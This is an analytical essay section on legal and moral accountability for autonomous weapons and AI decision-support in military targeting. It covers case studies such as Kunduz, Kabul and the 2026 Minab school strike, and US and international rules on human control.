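### Replies from defenders of ordinary responsibility

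Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, reports a reply to critics of these weapons, which is that they treat the weapons as agents when they are tools. On this view, whoever activates a weapon must make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly. The reply also removes one obstacle to command responsibility, the need to prove that the weapon committed a crime, because a commander who launches a weapon can be directly liable for that attack, as with artillery.

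Human Rights Watch had anticipated this argument and answered that the commander probably could not have foreseen the civilian deaths. But a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing a particular instance of it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note that in negligence law an autonomous system's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. Suppose, for illustration, that tests show a weapon picks a wrong target once in 50 attacks. A commander who launches 200 attacks should expect about four mistakes, and it would be hard to accept a claim that they were unforeseeable just because the commander could not tell which attacks would go wrong.

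This argument is strong for civil claims and discipline. It is weaker in criminal law, where the prosecutor must prove that the commander actually knew of the risk and that taking it was unjustified. If the army never told the commander about the tests, the commander may not have committed a crime, but those who withheld the results may still be seriously at fault.

Champagne and Tonkens have suggested that a sufficiently senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does, an arrangement Royakkers and Olsthoorn call a "blank check." Under their proposal, the army should not use the weapon if nobody accepts. Because the officer agrees freely, this answers much of Sparrow's complaint about fairness. But agreeing to be punished does not put the officer at fault, and courts do not normally convict people for volunteering. The proposal works better as a condition of deployment,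 since an officer whose career depends on a weapon will want to see its test results.

Designers are also harder to excuse than Sparrow thought. Royakkers and Olsthoorn cite Marcus Schulzke's argument that even a machine that learns can act only within a range its designers set. They also mention a gun in South Africa that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. A commander who used such a gun as instructed would be hard to blame, and an inquiry should start with how the gun was made and maintained.

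Defenders also argue that machines could make inquiries easier. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 45% of American soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade for killing or injuring an innocent person. A software log would not depend on soldiers' willingness to report each other, and it could record what data the software used, who approved the target and how long that person looked. But the log might not explain why a neural network classified a truck as a launcher, and Bo warns that this could seriously hamper an inquiry. The armed force also keeps the log, so outsiders can see it only if the force releases it.

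The replies show that someone is usually responsible for the decision to use a weapon, but not that this person committed a crime. The remaining gap is mainly in criminal liability for unexpected harm, where nobody knew enough to be reckless.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, has described an almost opposite danger, that a person will be blamed too readily. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's cases include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions that they had little practice in handling because of automation.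 Much of the public blame fell on them.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 partly fit this pattern, since an Army board wanted to reprimand an officer for a launch the officer may not have intended. Horowitz notes that nobody was held personally accountable, and asks whether autonomous weapons should meet a stricter standard than existing weapons.

An officer who approves targets from a list could easily be blamed in the same way. The approval record shows the officer's name and the time, while many offices share the decisions to buy the software, lower its threshold and demand more targets. A rule that a person must approve every strike can therefore provide someone to blame without giving that person any real power to prevent mistakes. A fair inquiry would examine what the officer could have known in the time available and who set that time limit.

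### Three strikes that people controlled

Three well-known American strikes led to no trials even though people controlled them from start to finish, which suggests that software is not the main obstacle to accountability.

In January 2015 a drone strike in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan killed two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage, Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian. President Obama disclosed the strike that April, apologised and took full responsibility for American counterterrorism operations. The US government reviewed the case and later agreed to pay Lo Porto's family more than €1 million, but it announced no punishments. Because the operation was secret, outsiders could not identify the people whose judgement had failed.

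On 3 October 2015 a crewed American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew were looking for another building, which the Taliban had occupied. Their targeting system first pointed to an open field, so they searched nearby for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew still relied on the description. Headquarters received the coordinates shortly before the attack and did not notice that they matched a hospital on the no-strike list. A simple automatic comparison with the list would probably have prevented the attack.

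The military disciplined 16 people over Kunduz, including a general, with measures ranging from counselling and reprimands to removal from command. Investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intentionally attacked a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry but did not get one.

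On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew and their commanders mistook an aid worker's car in Kabul for a car bomb. Their missile strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found mistakes, poor communication and confirmation bias, but no violation of the law. A child was visible in the video two minutes before launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted senior commanders' recommendations, which did not include punishing anyone.

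| Strike | Who chose the target | Who investigated | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostages, January 2015 | People, using surveillance of a compound | The US government, largely in secret | None announced |
| Kunduz hospital, October 2015 | The crew of a gunship, from a description | The US military | Administrative measures against 16 people |
| Kabul, August 2021 | People watching drone video | The Air Force's inspector general | None |
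| Minab school, February 2026 | Military staff using old intelligence and the Maven software | A general from outside Central Command, and a UN mission | None announced |

None of the first three strikes led to a criminal conviction, and the Uruzgan strike of 2010 brought only reprimands and admonishments. The main obstacles were that the law protects honest mistakes and that the armed forces investigated themselves. This weakens the claim that autonomous weapons would destroy a working system of accountability. It also means that restoring human control would not be enough to create such a system.

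Human Rights Watch still has a point about who could be charged. At Kunduz, investigators could reconstruct what the crew saw and believed. If the crew had recognised the hospital and fired anyway, a prosecutor would have had somebody to charge. If software had chosen the hospital as the target, investigators would have had no such belief to examine.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) calls it the American targeting error that killed the most children this century. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say some staff knew within hours.

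Reports of the death toll differ. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* (Stewart and Ali). Iranian state media put the total at 168, and Bo wrote in March that at least 175 had died. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher.

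The prosecutor's figure looks like the best available, because it is the most detailed and fits the numbers from a UN fact-finding mission. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, at Minab and Lamerd. Subtracting the 22 who died at Lamerd leaves 156 for Minab. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. However, these counts may all depend on Iranian records. *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (Fox News, 2026) quotes a journalist who follows Iranian reporting as saying in March that only regime sources had confirmed any figure. The journalist also asked what boys would have been doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so the school apparently taught both.

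The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, that database still listed the school as a military facility.

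Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them. Such a review was not mandatory and may not have caught the error.

The UN mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to consider the strike an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It found that the school building was the intended point of impact. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes its conclusion that the Americans knew of a "substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly. The mission also says they had intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was there, a detail missing from the leaked accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry.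 The White House and State Department rejected the report, which is not binding. Its findings concern the conduct of a state, and a court would still have to establish what particular people knew before convicting anyone.

The role of software is less certain. In March officials told reporters that an artificial intelligence error was unlikely, as Just Security noted, and the early inquiry blamed an outdated code in the target database. Bo also thought human error was the key factor. By September officials involved in the inquiry described a larger role for the Maven Smart System. They said staff entered the school into Maven with its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes. Some staff relied on Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected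 it to.

Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags problems. That suggests the earlier version did not do this reliably, but it does not prove that version malfunctioned.

According to these accounts, people had misclassified the school before the software received the record. No published evidence shows that software identified it as a target on its own. Excessive reliance on Maven is probably one reason the error was not caught, but this finding rests on anonymous officials' descriptions of an unpublished inquiry. Such reliance would be automation bias, and people would still be responsible for checking. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify a target applies at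 every stage at which an army uses decision-support software. Bo adds that feeding old data to such software when the software could flag the age of its sources would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

No single person is an obvious defendant. The analyst who noticed the changes had recorded them, but the staff who maintained the database may not have seen that note. The planners faced a demand for more than 1,000 strikes in a day, and the officers who approved the target may have assumed that a person or a system had already checked it. A prosecutor would look for someone who had seen evidence of a school, or who knew the record was old and deliberately skipped the check. Hegseth's staff cuts may have mattered more than any of these failures, but such policy decisions are hard to challenge through the legal routes. Representative Thomas Massie has instead introduced an impeachment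 resolution that cites the strike.

The Pentagon's inquiry into the Iran school strike could lead to discipline, but Prospect warned in March that individuals might face no sanctions even if it confirmed a serious mistake. Officials said in September that the inquiry's report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft would also seek its release. No public version had appeared by the second week of November.

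### One mistaken strike under four kinds of control

A hypothetical case shows how liability shifts as software takes over more of the targeting decision. A farmer drives a truck loaded with irrigation pipes along a valley road, with two children in the back. The attackers mistake the pipes for rocket tubes, and a missile kills all three, although nobody meant to kill civilians.

The crew of a remotely controlled drone watch the truck, report a launcher and fire once their commander approves. A pilot who noticed the children and kept quiet could face a criminal charge, and so could a commander who heard of serious doubts and ignored them. If they looked carefully and made an honest mistake, they probably committed no crime, though the armed force can discipline anyone who broke procedure.

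If software wrongly marks a truck as a target and an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, the officer is the easiest person to blame. A criminal case would need evidence that the officer knew the software often made this mistake, or saw something wrong on the screen. The case may be stronger against a superior who knew about the errors and still ordered approvals at that speed.

A human-supervised weapon beside a road might select a truck and fire unless its supervisor stops it within six seconds. Blaming the supervisor makes sense only if the display showed a reason to stop and six seconds was enough time to see it. Otherwise, responsibility may lie with the commander who switched on automatic mode beside a road that farmers used.

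When an unsupervised loitering munition finds a truck an hour after launch, nobody has seen the truck. A prosecutor can therefore examine only the decision to launch the weapon and the work of those who programmed, tested and approved it.

| Control | Main criminal suspect | What a prosecutor would need to prove | Others who might face discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The pilot or the commander who approved | They saw signs of civilians, or knew of serious doubts, and attacked anyway | Analysts who reported badly |
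| Machine proposal with human approval | The approving officer, or the superior who set the pace | They knew the proposals were unreliable and skipped the check | Staff who supplied old data |
| Human supervision | The commander who chose automatic mode | The commander knew that civilians used the road and the weapon could mistake them | A supervisor who had time to stop it |
| No supervision | The commander who ordered the launch | The commander knew that the weapon was likely to hit civilians there | Officers who approved the weapon without adequate tests |

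The attacking state would be responsible in all four versions if the strike broke the law. A manufacturer that had hidden a known fault could lose one of its defences, but the family would still have to overcome the immunity for combat.

Suppose that a week earlier the commander had read a warning that the software could misclassify trucks carrying pipes as launchers. The commander could then be reckless in any version of the case that uses the software, and the absence of a human operator would be no excuse. Without such a warning, a drone crew might still have seen the two children before firing, and firing anyway could have been a crime. Nobody was watching the loitering munition's camera feed, though the camera may have recorded the same children.

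## Official rules and plans on human control, 2012 to 2026

An armed force can punish an officer for skipping a check only if its rules required that check. The main rule for American weapons that can attack by themselves has since 2012 been Pentagon directive 3000.09, which calls for human judgment but doesn't specify how much. Since January 2026, the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, has been changing its policies on military artificial intelligence, citing speed as the main reason.

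### The roadmaps and "cognitive load"

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011) set out a 25-year vision in which unmanned systems would work smoothly with crewed ones "while gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making required". The reasons were largely about staffing. The Air Force calculated that it needed 1,750 pilots to keep 65 drone patrols in the air. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that analysts stared at "Death TV" for hours to find a single target.

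The roadmap was more cautious about weapons. It described four levels of autonomy, from machines for which a person makes every decision to machines that receive a goal and work out the tasks themselves. Armed unmanned systems used lethal force only at the lowest level. For "the foreseeable future", people would decide whether to use force and choose each target. The roadmap also warned that algorithms might "fail, and fail badly" in situations nobody had programmed them for. These passages suggest that the planned reduction in human control applied mainly to flying, driving and watching, although the vision sentence has no such limit.

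The Department of Defense left that sentence out of the vision in its next roadmap, published in January 2014, but still expected research to move towards systems that could decide and react "without human interaction". The roadmap distinguished between executing a mission and performing one. A machine that executes a mission follows a preprogrammed plan, while one that performs it can depart from the plan to reach the goal. For armed machines, the roadmap referred readers to Directive 3000.09.

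In March 2016, Reese (2016) repeated the sentence with a different ending in *OUSD Unmanned Systems Update*, telling an industry conference on ground robots that the Pentagon now envisaged "a gradual reduction in the cognitive load for the decision making process". Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. Reducing it is a much milder ambition than reducing human control, because people can do less mental work and still make the whole decision.

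The same software could serve both aims. A program that searches hours of video and shows an officer the ten most likely rocket launchers saves the officer a lot of work, but it also determines which launchers the officer sees. The slides do not explain the new wording. The 2012 directive may have prompted it, or the speaker may have wanted a less alarming phrase. Either way, a five-page briefing is much weaker evidence of policy than a roadmap that a senior official approved.

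### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Its original purpose was to make "unintended engagements" less likely. The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, listed possible causes including human error, coding mistakes, poor communications and enemy hacking.

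The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Its central rule requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who studies a stretch of coast and then launches a radar-hunting munition over it for one hour might satisfy the rule without seeing the radar that the munition hits.

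The directive does not define "appropriate", but some of the requirements around it are more concrete:

- The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it.
- The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- The controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the machine will take by itself.
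- Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the services must certify their training.

If Hawley's account is right, clear controls might have prevented the second Patriot accident of 2003 by warning the officer that "ready" would result in a launch.

### Which weapons need senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both approvals, joined by the under secretary for research for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The weapon needs both approvals again after a substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets, or to the countermeasures it is likely to face. The directive bans no class of autonomous weapon outright.

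Four groups of weapons can skip the senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode. The second and third are human-supervised weapons that defend against objects, not people. One of these groups protects crewed bases and vehicles from very fast or numerous attacks, and the other, exempt since 2023, protects drones and uncrewed vessels. The fourth uses non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, for example by jamming a radar. All four still need a legal review and ordinary approval.

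The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed machines, mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand or with a laser. The table shows how its rules would apply to the kinds of system described in earlier sections if the American armed forces wanted to buy a new one.

| System | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Loitering munition that finds radars by itself | Yes |
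| Sentry gun that can fire at people without approval | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | No |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed vessel against drones | No |
| Drone that steers itself onto a target its operator has marked | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Laser-guided missile | Outside the directive |
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | Outside the directive |
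| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Outside the directive, unless the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon |

Two of these answers depend heavily on how the Pentagon describes a system. A weapon is exempt as semi-autonomous if nobody intends it to work autonomously, whatever its software could do. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points out that some weapons that could act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of policy. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its approved category without permission. That protection depends on accurate records of which mode a crew used, and an inspector of South Korea's sentry guns would need the same kind of records.

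CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A program such as Maven could then need a review even if it helped to aim only ordinary missiles. The argument is strong because an error in such a program can affect thousands of targets. But it is hard to decide which software should need a review, because a database with an outdated entry for a school can be just as dangerous and involves no autonomy.

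### The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure behind the six-step cycle, but did not announce it. Bloomberg obtained the document and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating each action. It also describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

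In the terms used here, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. Ship defences have worked this way against missiles for decades, but the doctrine covers targeting in general. It also suggests that the speed of future war and enemies' progress in artificial intelligence may require "completely autonomous systems".

The same document warns commanders against relying too much on a program's output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. It adds material on reducing civilian harm and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever automated tools they use. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the revision had taken several years, so the war with Iran may have had little influence on it.

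When asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's artificial intelligence did not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remained "in charge of every decision". The official was describing the present and the new chapter describes a possible future, so the two do not contradict each other. However, the Phalanx and the Patriot can both fire without a person's approval in automatic mode, so the claim about autonomous targeting holds only if the official did not count them as artificial intelligence. The official also did not define "critical".

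### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

The change of course had begun in January. On the 9th, the Pentagon issued three memoranda for an "AI-first" force working at wartime speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises them for contractors. In a speech that month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. Alignment here means how well a system does what its makers and users want.

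On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security, replacing one that President Biden had signed in October 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was to ensure that the armed forces adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

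Respect for the chain of command is a different standard from human judgment over the use of force. A weapon that attacks only where and when a general has authorised it meets the chain-of-command standard, even if no person chooses its targets. The order does not specify whether this new standard replaces the human judgment standard or adds to it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). His office highlighted the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, also expressed some caution. He could imagine artificial intelligence determining which targets to hit, but said people must be confident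 that it would use violence only where they intended, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new directive appears to have become public by early December, and reports that autumn on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons do not mention one. The Pentagon could have finished one without an announcement, as it did with the targeting doctrine. As far as is publicly known, the 2023 text still applies.

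### The dispute with Anthropic

Until 2026 a supplier's contract could also limit what the armed forces did with its software. In January Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons. Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, and it sued. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The June memorandum requires agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, as Crowell & Moring's *National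 Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* explains. The government's objection to supplier limits has some force, since it is odd for a private company to settle rules of war. But "any lawful use" restricts little, because no American law or treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons.

### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June to put much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tries to give it content. Autonomous weapons and military artificial intelligence would need:

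- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The records would be the most useful change for anyone investigating a strike. The draft would also create a central collection of failures and near misses to warn commanders about problems other units had encountered.

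The requirement for intervention could be the hardest to meet. Armed forces want autonomous drones largely because enemies jam radio links, and operators cannot stop a drone once its link is jammed. A strict reading of the draft would rule out weapons that search for targets after losing contact. The Pentagon would surely prefer a looser reading, which would only require a stop function that works while the link is working.

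The draft would prohibit artificial intelligence from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It would rely on the Pentagon's office for operational testing to check that weapons work against a capable enemy. The Pentagon had just proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

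### The audit of ten projects

The directive requires artificial intelligence in weapons to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles, and a 2021 memorandum turned those principles into six tenets on matters such as oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office reported how ten of more than 300 projects were applying the tenets. Besides the monitoring gaps and risks already described, the report noted that officials from four projects said their requirements did not match the tenets.

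Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps, and some were at an early stage, so the audit does not show that the Pentagon ignores its principles. Ten projects also cannot represent 300. More worrying, the office that helps to teach the tenets was allowed to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. According to KJZZ, the audit found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets come from a memorandum rather than a binding instruction. The Pentagon agreed to clarify who oversees the work and to address the shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

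### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes. The plan covers unmanned systems in general, many of which are controlled by an operator, and not only weapons that choose their own targets, as the name suggests. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would set up its own component of the command.

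The command has not yet been established. The president can create it under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation and its planned powers over budgets and purchases may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Hegseth named the preparatory work Project Agincourt and put Owen West in charge of it. A memorandum of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing a commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Under the memorandum, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

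In an October letter, West and a colleague wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon bought in large numbers and which it dropped, MeriTalk reported. Soldiers have good reason to welcome this after decades of slow and expensive programmes. Combat is a realistic test of whether a drone survives jamming, but it is a terrible way to discover that its software confuses farm trucks with launchers. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing before an autonomous weapon reaches the troops. The letter does not cancel that requirement, but a command whose leaders will judge it by speed may come to see the testing as an obstacle.

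### From the 2015 letter to the Geneva talks

International rules have moved much more slowly. In April 2015 diplomats and experts met in Geneva for five days to discuss autonomous weapons under the UN convention on conventional weapons, their second such meeting. The talks were informal, and participants could not negotiate anything. A handful of states, including Pakistan and Cuba, wanted a ban. Britain said it saw no need for one because the law of war already regulated these weapons. Human Rights Watch had published *Mind the Gap*, its study of accountability, a few days earlier.

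That July, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics released an open letter on autonomous weapons at a conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, organised the letter, and more than 1,000 people had signed it by the time it appeared, including Stephen Hawking and Demis Hassabis. The letter gave the example of a small armed helicopter that searches for people who match set criteria and kills them. Its definition excluded cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions.

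The signatories thought such weapons were feasible "within years, not decades". Their main argument was that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no rare materials, only cheap parts and software, so once a major power started an arms race the weapons would spread to dictators, terrorists and anyone who wanted to kill members of a particular ethnic group. The signatories acknowledged that replacing soldiers with machines would save some soldiers' lives, but said it would also make going to war easier. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

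The prediction about cost has proved largely accurate. Cheap drones with image recognition are common in Ukraine, though operators still choose most of their targets. The proposed ban was narrower than many people assumed, because the word "offensive" would have allowed a gun that defends a ship. The word would also have caused disputes, since an army can describe almost any weapon as defensive.

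In 2016 states set up a formal group of experts, which agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 states asked the group to work out elements of a possible agreement, but did not decide whether the result would be binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who has called autonomous weapons that kill "morally repugnant", wanted a treaty by 2026. By September 2026 the group had agreed only on its non-binding text.

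In November 2026 the convention's member states met in Geneva and gave the talks a two-year mandate. They adopted no treaty and have yet to decide whether to adopt binding rules and how much human control such rules would require over each attack.

Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons and has opposed new binding rules. The United States has preferred voluntary commitments and its own reviews. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has argued for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects the user cannot adequately predict. The rules would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target, time, area and situation, and require human supervision. Under that proposal, a sentry gun could not fire at people by itself. A ship could keep its missile defences, and a radar-hunting munition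 might be allowed if it flew only briefly over an area without civilians.

More than 120 states support negotiating a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Supporters could negotiate outside it, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia has joined either treaty.
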